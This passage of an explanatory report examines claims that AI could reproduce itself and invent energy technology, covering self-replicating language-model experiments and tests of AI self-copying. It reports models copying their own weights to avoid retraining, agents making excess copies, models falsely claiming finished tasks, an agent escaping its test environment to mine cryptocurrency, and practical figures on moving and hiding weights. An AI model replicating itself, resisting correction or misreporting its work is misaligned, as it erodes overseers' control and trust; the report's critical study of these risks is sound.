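# Could AI reproduce itself and invent better energy technology? The claims and the evidence from automated research

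## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Automated research means using artificial intelligence (AI) for work that scientists and engineers would otherwise do, such as proposing a design, testing it and deciding what to try next. Some people predict that AI systems will copy or rebuild themselves, direct robots that build more robots, and invent energy technology, including better nuclear reactors, far faster than people could. These predictions are often made together, but copying a computer program, building a robot and designing a reactor have little in common, so success at one is weak evidence about the others.

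### The claims

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

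The argument depends largely on the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people build the first one, and it is better than people at design, it can presumably improve on itself. Later improvements may be harder to find, so they won't necessarily be as large or come as quickly. The argument also doesn't establish when the first machine will exist. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (the quotation site organism.earth reproduces the passage), but nobody did. That counts against his timing more than his reasoning, though it is a reason to be wary of dates that others have since attached to the same reasoning.

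"Better machines" also covers several processes that run at very different speeds. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, separates improvements in software, in chip design, and in the number of chips factories produce in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). By its estimate, training a new leading AI system takes about three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

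Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, has made the boldest claim about machines that build machines. *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet* (Shaikh, 2026) reports that a user of the social network X, who had read about plans to launch vast amounts of AI computing into space, asked whether this was how "von Neumann probes" start. On 3 February 2026 Musk answered yes, and wrote that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, would be "the first Von Neumann machine", "capable of building civilization by itself on any viable ...". The name refers to the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could build copies of itself, though Musk's post only implies the copying. He returned to the idea in March, this time describing robots that replicate themselves from raw materials found in space, according to Basenor's *Elon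 Musk* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog and so a weak source.

His forecasts for Earth are easier to check. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US30 trillion to global economy* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 he told a G20 meeting on innovation that the world would have more than a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each about five times as productive as a person. *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* (2026), from the Spanish news site OKDIARIO, gives his reasoning: AI improves software, software runs robots, and once there are enough robots they make more robots. It also reports that in April 2025 Musk promised thousands of Optimus robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of that year, but that in July 2026 Tesla was still installing its first production lines for them. Musk has been fairly candid about the starting point. In November 2025 he said, "There are no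 useful humanoid robots at this point," according to an informal transcript by Shimabukuro (2025). Stanciuc's *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was saying Tesla lacked the data to train Optimus. The "Von Neumann machine" is a hope for a future product, and no test results support it yet.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made all the claims in one short essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025). He wrote that robots able to build other robots "aren't that far off". He imagined people making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, after which the robots would run the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centres. He called the current use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in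 the 2030s.

Much of the essay is conditional. Altman wrote that if AI could do a decade's research in a month, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. He is right, but the condition itself needs evidence. He named no technology that would supply the abundant energy. heise's *Altman*, a sceptical reply from the German technology site, points out that Altman and OpenAI invest in fusion, the merging of light atomic nuclei to release energy.

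Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has been more specific. He told Fortune (2026) to expect a "new golden era of discovery" in ten to fifteen years, with AI finding new materials that solve the energy crisis through fusion or solar power. On DeepMind's podcast, in the episode *The future of intelligence* (2025; transcript at Versolexis), his targets included better batteries, a room-temperature superconductor (a material that carries current without loss and needs no cooling), and help for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion reactors. By June 2026, in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he was still "sure" that AI would help with energy and climate. He also said the field had to "stop talking in the hypothetical" about curing cancer and actually cure it, and the same standard seems fair for reactors. He added that some of his peers sounded far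 too certain, and that fundraising might be part of the reason.

### Models, weights, agents and evaluators

Most of the systems behind these forecasts contain a language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that start out more or less random. During training, a second program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions a little closer to the actual text. The finished weights are stored in a file. Whoever has the file can run the model, but only with enough suitable chips. Some developers let anyone download the file, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

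A language model alone only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats. An agent can edit files, rent a server, start a simulation or operate a laboratory instrument if someone has given it access.

An evaluator is whatever scores a proposed solution. It may be a program that checks a mathematical proof, a simulation of water flowing past hot metal, or a furnace and an X-ray machine. Machine search depends heavily on the evaluator. A program proposes many candidates, the evaluator scores them, and the program keeps and alters the best, then repeats the cycle. In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes what he looks for in a scientific problem that suits present methods: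 a huge number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator from which a system can learn how those combinations behave, and a clear quantity to maximize or minimize. He counts fusion and materials design among the problems that fit.

The quality and speed of the evaluator probably matter as much as the ability of whatever generates the proposals. A computer can time a new program in seconds, but a new alloy may need weeks in a furnace before anyone knows whether it is any good. Forethought similarly argues, in discussing chips, that automatic feedback is harder to get for hardware research than for software research because the experiments are physical.

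### Three senses of "reproduce"

A headline that AI can reproduce itself might refer to any of three events.

In self-copying, an AI system starts a second running copy of itself from the same weights. The copy is no more capable than the original. Technically, this is a file transfer followed by starting a program, which people do with open-weight models every day. It is notable when an agent does it without help. The agent has to get hold of the weights, find a computer with enough memory and suitable chips, and get past any security protecting either one.

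In reproduction by training, a model produces the program and the data from which a new model learns. The new model has its own weights and may be better or worse than its parent. Good's argument requires this kind of reproduction, with each generation better than the last. Altman's "larval version" falls short of this by his own account, since he distinguishes researchers who use AI tools from an AI system that updates its own code without human involvement.

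Musk and Altman are also talking about physical self-replication, in which machines make more machines of the same kinds, along with the tools and parts this needs. A robot that assembles a second robot from motors and chips that people made elsewhere does a useful but small part of that job. Altman's list of tasks runs from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and running factories.

These can depend on one another. Every running copy of a model needs chips, so the supply of computers limits self-copying, and only factories can increase that supply. But an agent that copies its weights to a rented server does not show that it can mine copper. And a robot factory could in principle expand for years using software that never improves.

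### Four grades of invention

"AI has designed a better reactor part" is just as elastic. At least four different achievements could lie behind such a sentence:

- **A better score in simulation.** A computer model of the physics rates the new design above the old one. Nobody has made anything.
- **A laboratory result.** Someone has made the part or the material, and measurements on it show the improvement, usually at small scale and for a short time.
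- **A working prototype.** The new part does its job inside a complete machine, under real temperatures, loads and radiation.
- **A technology in use.** Regulators allow it, customers pay for it, and it goes on working for years.

In an invented example, a finned steel insert sits in a reactor's coolant channel and helps carry heat away from the fuel. With the existing insert, the hottest point reaches 620 °C. Engineers use a search program to try 1,000 fin shapes in a simulation of the coolant flow. The best shape lowers the hottest point by 32 degrees, to 588 °C, for the same pumping power, so it is a better part, judging by the simulation.

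A workshop then prints the insert in steel, and technicians test it in an electrically heated rig. The hottest point measures 618 °C. After two days, several fins crack.

The cracks formed because thin fins shake in fast coolant. The search moved towards thin fins because they shed heat well. The simulation treated them as rigid, so the score did not penalise shapes that would shake until they broke.

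Choosing the best of many simulated shapes could explain the missing 30 degrees. Suppose that none of the 1,000 shapes is really better than the old insert, and that the simulation is off by a random amount for each one, with a standard deviation of 10 °C (about two thirds of the errors are smaller than that). If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the largest error in a shape's favor will average about 3.2 standard deviations. The winning shape would then look about 32 °C cooler with no real improvement. Actual errors are not independent, because similar shapes share the same mistakes, which usually weakens the effect but rarely removes it. The more candidates a program tries against an imperfect evaluator, the more likely it is that the winner came first because of the evaluator's errors.

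Simulation is still useful, because a good one rules out thousands of bad ideas with little effort. Hassabis hopes biology will work this way, with exploration done on the computer and the laboratory kept for validation. But a simulated gain only justifies running the experiment and can't replace it. Even if the insert had survived the rig, a prototype would still have had to withstand neutrons, which make steel brittle over years of service.

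In software, the gap between a good score and a working product can be very small. When the invention is a faster program, timing it on the chip where it will run is already a real measurement. A string of successes in software is therefore weaker evidence about reactors than one might hope.

### Who did what

It is also difficult to assign credit. Four questions help separate the AI system's contribution from that of the people around it: who chose the problem, who supplied the evaluator, who selected the output, and who checked it. With the finned insert, engineers chose the channel and the target and provided the simulation, the program selected the shape, and technicians found that it didn't work. The headline "AI designs reactor part" would be accurate but would omit nearly all of this.

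AlphaFold is a real case, and a much more successful one. This DeepMind system predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Hassabis chose the problem. He told the Stanford audience in McDowell's transcript that he had first heard about it from a friend at university and judged that solving it would open up other research. Biologists provided the standard for a right answer, having worked out some 150,000 structures in the laboratory over decades. DeepMind released predictions for all 200 million known proteins, so there was almost no selection of results. Each prediction came with an estimate of how reliable each part was, which helped biologists decide what to trust and what to test. The AI system's own contribution was enormous but narrow. It predicted each protein's structure in seconds, where laboratory work could take years.

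Selection is a particular concern in other cases. If an agent produces a hundred proposals and a scientist publishes only the one that works, readers see a perfect record, even though the agent's success rate was one per cent and it took the scientist's judgement to identify the success. There is a similar concern when only employees of the company that announced a result have verified it.

Choosing the problem may be the hardest part of research to hand over to AI. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science. He expects hypotheses to come from human experts for the next decade or so, though AI might make those experts ten or a hundred times more efficient. Such a gain would change energy research a great deal, but this is a weaker claim than Good's. A machine that improves its own successors without people would have to choose what to improve,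 find a way to measure it, and notice when the measurement was wrong.

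## Reproduction from a description: language models that train their offspring

Good's argument depends on machines that make new machines, and it isn't obvious that a machine can make another one as complicated as itself. If it works from a plan, the plan has to describe the whole machine, including the plan itself. The plan would then have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. John von Neumann solved this problem in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and a recent preprint applies his solution to language models.

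### One description, two uses

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir full of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has a constructor, which builds any machine from a description, and a copier, which duplicates any description without acting on it. A controller makes the constructor build a machine and the copier duplicate the description, then puts the duplicate inside the new machine and releases it. If the description is of the original machine's own constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds all three, adds a copy of the description, and releases a machine exactly like itself.

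There is no infinite regress because the description covers only the three working parts, not itself. The offspring still gets a description because the copier can duplicate one without interpreting it. The machine therefore uses the same text twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. An English sentence can do the same, so that anyone who follows it writes out the original sentence: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

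Von Neumann compared the description to a gene. A random change to it usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. But the description may also include an extra device that the machine builds along with its offspring. An error in that part changes the device without preventing reproduction, so later generations inherit the change. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, this mattered to him because he wanted a lineage whose abilities could grow until its members solved difficult problems.

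His machine needed a designer, but much simpler replicators can arise without one. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes (a byte holds one character). The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and split it back into two. Nothing in the set-up rewarded copying, but self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

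The team attributed this mainly to programs rewriting one another, but that explanation has not held up well. In *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google group, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs. Completely random strings took 29 million, but strings drawn so that half the bytes were valid instructions took only 450,000. Replicators could therefore appear without interaction, though they needed it to spread.

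Replicators in that language are short, so they arise by chance fairly easily. In SUBLEQ, where the shortest known replicator is 60 bytes, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in billions of executions. A program that trains a language model is a thousand bytes or more, so a person or an AI system almost certainly has to write it.

### A model that trains its child

In the single-author preprint *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built language models that reproduce from a description by training their offspring. Hintze plans to release the code once a journal accepts the paper. Until then, other groups can't easily repeat the experiments, although the appendix includes the main programs in full.

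A language model can't normally read its own weights, so it can't describe itself by inspection. Hintze's models instead carry a "genome", a string of text that is also a Python program. Surrounding software, which Hintze calls "the box", runs the cycle:

1. The box runs the genome in an empty folder. The genome writes a second program, the trainer.
2. The box runs the trainer on a file containing the genome. The trainer sets up a new model with random weights and trains it to produce the genome's text, byte by byte, after the prompt "Let there be life!"
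3. The trainer saves the finished model.
4. The box gives the new model the same prompt and draws its answer one byte at a time, at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The answer is the offspring's genome, and the cycle begins again.

As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome is both a set of instructions and something to copy, though here it is copied through training. The random draws sometimes produce a wrong byte, which is a mutation. The box supplies the Python language, a machine-learning library, the prompt, the random draws and the computing time, but it never inspects or repairs a genome. It also blocks access to the network and to the parent's model file, so an offspring can't copy its parent's weights.

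The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes, which trained a network with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes from each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. That implies roughly one wrong byte in 5,400 if errors are independent. Every error was fatal. In one genome, the instruction to save "offspring.model" had changed to "ox.tering.model", so the box found no model under the expected name.

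To test whether offspring inherit harmless errors, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that Python ignores. In one viable offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had turned into "evs." All 20 of its children had the same misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

The replicator therefore works, but it is a tiny model that can only output one program. Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model made by Anthropic, designed it but did not reproduce itself. Claude also wrote the genome and the box and ran the experiments, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results.

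Hintze then asked other models to write a genome, giving them only a description of the box and a requirement that the offspring be a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two of seven mid-sized open-weight models also succeeded, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which have 27 billion and 31 billion weights. None of the eighteen small or compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded. When Hintze put the request directly to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's content filter blocked it, although the same model, working as a coding agent, had written every ancestor in the study.

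These counts are rough because each flagship and mid-sized model had a single conversation of up to five attempts. Luck probably played a part, since Qwen3.8 27B failed where Qwen3.6 27B succeeded. The broad pattern, that the job requires a capable model but not a specific one, still seems believable. The job is to write a short script for training a small transformer, and any model trained on public code will have learned from similar scripts.

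### Whether supplied software disqualifies it

Hintze defends calling this self-reproduction, even though the model only produces text and the box does everything else, on the grounds that no known organism builds itself from scratch. A virus uses its host's raw materials, metabolism and copying machinery. Von Neumann's machine needed a reservoir of finished parts. The programs in *Computational Life* needed an interpreter to run them, and *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that this interpreter stays fixed throughout.

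That is a good answer to anyone who demands complete independence, since people would fail the test too, but it doesn't settle how much help is too much. Von Neumann noted that his list of parts could be reduced to a single kind if that part did enough. A machine made of one part that already copies itself would prove nothing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the more demanding case, in which the environment's rules are simple and general and the replicator contains the constructor, as in artificial worlds like the one von Neumann later designed.

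Hintze's models fall somewhere in between. The genome specifies the network, the training text and the training procedure, and the box would run a very different genome just as easily. But the genome fits in 1,791 bytes only because it uses a huge library, which lets a single line run the whole method for adjusting weights. The description "reproduces as a virus does" seems fair.

For the forecasts, it matters more whether the supplied things are hard to get. Python and the library are free, and an agent with access to a suitable computer could carry out the box's steps itself. Chips and electricity are much scarcer.

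### What selection improves

Inherited errors make evolution possible if some of them are helpful. Hintze tested this with a replicator that was deliberately poor at copying itself. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. The replicator's training settings, such as the width of the network and the size of each adjustment to the weights, came from 48 comment lines, so a mutation could alter them without breaking the program.

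Each of 100 models could use up to 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training the ancestor took 15.6 trillion and each offspring genome took another 1 trillion, so the ancestor could produce 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 models at random, without scoring them for quality. But a model that copied itself badly produced offspring that couldn't develop.

After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for nearly all of the gain. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings; one mutation made the network slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 models that could still reproduce at the end had inherited both. This result comes from a single population and one lucky pair of mutations. The population came close to failing, since only 7 to 12 of its 100 models were viable in generations 1 to 3.

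The wrong measure can easily ruin such a process, as it did in an earlier population where Hintze chose parents by how little compute they used for training. A mutant that barely trained its model scored well despite doing its job badly, like the thin fins in the invented reactor example. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population ended in generation 18.

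Better copying has little practical use, so Hintze also gave a lineage a task. Its genome carried a table of 64 letters that controlled play in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The genome also made the offspring vary this table while leaving most of the rest alone. The box chose high-scoring offspring at every step, and the table was perfect after 107 steps, or 1.25 hours on one graphics chip. The same search run on the table alone, without any language model, improved about as fast, so the language model passed the table on without adding any insight into the game.

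Another lineage, selected for accurate copying with few resources, reduced the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold. The network also lost its attention layer, which lets a transformer relate one piece of text to another but isn't needed by a model that only outputs a fixed string. Under this kind of selection, the descendants became less like capable language models.

### Why exact copies don't evolve

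Training a new model for every generation takes far more computation than copying a weight file, which also produces an exact duplicate. But identical copies can't evolve, because the next generation will be the same whichever ones survive. An AI system that spreads by copying its own file could therefore become numerous without its copies getting better at anything.

Hintze tried a compromise in which the weights were the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's own weight file and changed a few weights at random. Hintze started 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and ran them for up to 5,000 generations, selecting for performance on the block game. The ancestor got 50% of the trials right, and the populations stalled at 57 to 60% on average.

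At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. A random change to the weights is more likely to garble the copying program than to improve the player, and the damage built up faster than selection could remove it. Another 12 populations stopped improving. In each, the models had begun to write two stray characters that turned the mutation instruction into a comment, so they made exact copies, which gave them an advantage over relatives with damaged offspring. Hintze tried to prevent this by barring exact copies from reproducing, but all 80 populations run under that rule died out.

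These networks had only 10,761 weights, and Hintze tried few other designs, so larger models might do better. Still, the result makes it seem less pressing to worry that stray copies of an AI system would evolve on their own into something more capable. It has much less bearing on Good's argument, in which a machine improves its successor by design rather than through copying errors. Hintze suggests one such method: a model copies its weights, then trains the copy further on text that the lineage inherits and varies. Nobody appears to have tested it in that form.

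### Teaching a child what the parent knows

The models described so far contained almost no knowledge. Forecasts about AI building AI concern models with far more knowledge than a genome of manageable length could hold. Hintze's last experiment used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion weights and is one of the smallest language models in general use. The model was too small to write a genome, so Hintze first trained it to output a 14,258-byte genome from memory.

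This genome writes two programs. One makes the parent generate text, and the other trains a child with random starting weights on that text. The child learns to match the probabilities the parent gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), because these carry more information than the chosen tokens alone. The child also trains on the genome at regular intervals.

The child learned the genome well but much less of everything else. After training on 2 billion tokens of the parent's text, 13 of 16 offspring genomes were viable and 11 were exact. On seven standard tests, the child recovered 36% of its parent's margin over chance. On a four-choice test where guessing scores 25% and the parent scores 65%, a child with that recovery would score about 39%. The child correctly answered 28 of 100 simple factual questions, compared with the parent's 79, and passed 39% of its attempts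 at easy programming problems, compared with 81%.

Hintze fitted curves to these results to estimate the effect of more text. The best fit for the test scores levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line that keeps rising fits equally well, so it is too early to say that the child's scores would stop improving. The longest projection extends to 100 billion tokens, fifty times as many as any child received.

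So far, only the tiny models have kept reproducing across generations; no real language model has. One child, trained on 800 million tokens, produced a genome that trained a grandchild, but the grandchild was trained on only 100 million tokens and had no viable offspring. With more training text, the grandchild might have reproduced, since a child trained on 100 million tokens failed in the same way.

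The lost knowledge fits a wider pattern that researchers call model collapse. Suppose a parent mentions an obscure fact, on average, once in a million documents. If it generates a million documents for its child, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A child that isn't trained on the fact will hardly ever pass it on. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) traces the systematic study of collapse to Shumailov and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that errors accumulate early and that rare events later disappear permanently. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that language models can stay fluent while losing facts, which makes the damage easy to miss.

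According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models learn only from the output of other models. Mixing in real data helps, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the share of real data remains high, and work arguing that accumulating old data alongside new only delays the decline. *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that careful accumulation can prevent the worst degradation. A sealed lineage like Hintze's has no real data to add, but an agent with internet access or an AI company would. Collapse is therefore a serious obstacle to a model teaching its child from memory, but a smaller one to AI systems that help build new models by other means.

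Cost is the other obstacle. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, roughly two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments. The Qwen team trained the parent on about 36 trillion tokens, so the original training took about

6 × (0.6 × 10⁹ weights) × (36 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

The child's 2 billion tokens are one 18,000th of that 36 trillion. Generating them and training on them takes about two days on a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and Hintze estimates the rent at $100 to $200. At the same pace, 36 trillion tokens would take that chip nearly a century. Ten thousand chips could finish in under four days if the work divided perfectly, so the expense is a much greater obstacle for a hobbyist or a runaway agent than for a large company. The expense also rises with the size of the model. The smallest model that wrote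 a working genome has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, and training a child of its own size on the same amount of text would take about 45 times the computation.

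## Copying a running AI system to another computer

Copying a trained model's weight file avoids the cost of training a new model. Malicious software has spread from computer to computer for decades, and the newer worry is that an AI agent might spread the same way and survive attempts to shut it down.

### What a lasting copy needs

A lasting copy needs the model's weights, the supporting software, a computer that can run them, and either money to rent that computer or another way to access it. It also has to keep running when the computer's owner or the model's developer tries to stop it.

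The difficulty of copying an AI system depends largely on whether its model's weights are public. An agent built on an open-weight model can download its own weights from a public site, so its main problems are finding a computer and keeping access to it. A hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, can't normally access its own weights, so it would first have to steal a closely guarded file.

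*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, getting a copy running on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access for long periods. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families. In one family, the agent signs up for a simulated cloud-computing account. In another, it must set up copies of itself across a small network, and the copies must be able to do the same.

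Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. But the scoring was generous, because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed only one success. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has a slightly better than even chance of passing. This scoring is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can ever do a task, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model would get through a long series of steps before a mistake alerted someone.

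The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency payments, and they persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a mock bank-style identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to take model weights protected by realistic security. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement predicted that later models would do much better on the identity check because image generators had improved since the tests. Some scores may have understated what the models could do, because a few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others claimed to have finished tasks they hadn't started.

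RepliBench gives stronger evidence that a model can't copy itself than that it can. A model that fails at an essential part of the process probably can't copy itself, but, as AISI pointed out, one that passes every part might still fail to combine them.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) put success on its self-replication tests at over 60%, up from under 5% two years earlier. The tests use simplified tasks, so this doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of copying itself across the internet. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they still had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers.

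### Copying on request

AI models made complete copies of themselves as early as 2024, when researchers at Fudan University told two open-weight models to do so. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in nine. With so few trials, the difference could easily be luck. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts without human help, which was notable at the time. But they already had access to the machine and the tools to work on it, so the experiment left out most of the tasks that models struggled with in RepliBench.

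*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit Palisade Research, added the step of gaining access to another computer. Success rose from 6% to 81% across Anthropic models released within a year of each other. However, the targets were deliberately weak, and the hosted models installed another model's weights instead of their own.

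### Copying without being told to

An agent that can copy itself when asked may never try to unless asked. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025, revised April 2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested 21 models without telling them to replicate. Each agent ran a service on a computer cluster it had permission to manage, and each model had ten trials in each of two settings.

In one setting, the service received more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to return the load to a healthy level. Adding copies is the normal remedy, so the researchers counted a trial as excessive only if the agent made more copies than it needed. Over the ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies and never exceeded the limit, while Qwen2.5 72B made 66 and exceeded it every time.

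In the other setting, the agent was told to keep a service available while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Here the order of the two models reversed, with Claude Sonnet 4 making too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

That claim seems too strong. An agent that has to keep a service available while something deletes its copies has an obvious reason to make spares, and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only about six per trial. The hosted language models ran outside the cluster, so those agents were copying the surrounding software and not the weights.

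Some of the results are also inconsistent. In the second setting, several models supposedly replicated in 40 to 80% of trials but made no copies in total. When the researchers forbade agents to use the cluster's resources, they wrote that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their figures show Claude Sonnet 4 adding copies in every trial. They also argue that a threat of shutdown can override the ban. Their main example is very weak evidence, since OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials out of ten without the threat and three with it.

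The study is more convincing on a narrower point, that a model's restraint in one situation is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. An earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite supports this. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This was also a controlled test, and the researchers had given the model a specific reason to copy its weights. In its December 2025 report, AISI said there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

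### Size, cost and detection

A language model is an awkward thing to smuggle. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 122 billion weights takes up

122 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 244 × 10⁹ bytes, or 244 gigabytes (GB).

At eight bits per byte, 244 gigabytes is 1,952 gigabits. Sending that much data at full speed would take about 33 minutes on a connection that carries one gigabit per second, and about 27 hours on a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second.

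The copy then has to fit into the memory of expensive processors. At 244 GB, it would need at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the memory needed, and the 122-billion-weight model that Air and colleagues used took up about 119 GB and ran on two such chips. Renting both chips costs $5 to $8 an hour, or roughly $44,000 to $70,000 for a year of continuous use, so an agent without a steady income would need to use somebody else's computer without paying.

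Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, said that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would be extremely noisy, and so easy to detect, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought Palisade's results might look far less impressive on a network with even a medium level of monitoring. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that the most powerful models couldn't feasibly copy themselves at present because they need so much computing power. He is more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack.

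Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely transfer large model files, and that organisations often take days to discover an intrusion. This is a fair answer to the point about noise, though the owner of a costly chip may well notice that someone else is using it. They concede that few computers on the internet have suitable chips, and that finding ones an agent could get into is probably the main bottleneck. But they expect this to become easier as capable models shrink and more computers come with powerful chips. The smallest model that completed their test has 27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 54 GB, which fits on a single data-centre chip and takes about seven minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

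Zhou and Freeman (2026), two Anthropic researchers, take the argument about shrinking models much further. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they wrote in October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Such a population would have no central point to switch off, and they expect it to double in a matter of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about a thousand in a month, provided that the copies kept finding suitable devices and nobody removed any.

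Their experiments fall well short of this. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is impressive for its size. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two other tests. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about 43 minutes, and an agent may need many thousands to finish a job.

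In the other test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, spread to all eight machines of a closed network in four of five trials. The machines imitated cheap devices, required no login, and were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. His objection has merit for this test, because shutting down the separate server would have stopped the spread. Zhou and Freeman disclosed these limits. Their prediction depends on small models reaching GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, which they call a rough estimate.

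### Outside the laboratory

As of late October 2026, there appears to be no confirmed case of an AI system making a lasting copy of itself outside a test. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet spread a language model from machine to machine in the wild. AI agents have caused trouble on real systems since then. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which runs to 24 October, includes a false tip to the Philadelphia police, apparent attempts to break into a Canadian government website, and fake identities that an Anthropic model created to get a person to approve malicious software. None of these incidents required a model to run its own weights on a computer it had taken over.

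Volunteers have also been looking for traces of agents on public websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that one group found likely activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. An agent could also have posted to these sites without the model having been copied, because the model may have been running on its developer's servers.

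Live Science describes a December 2025 report by scientists linked to Alibaba that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is a way to obtain money, which is one of the requirements for a lasting copy, but it isn't self-copying.

### How developers classify the ability

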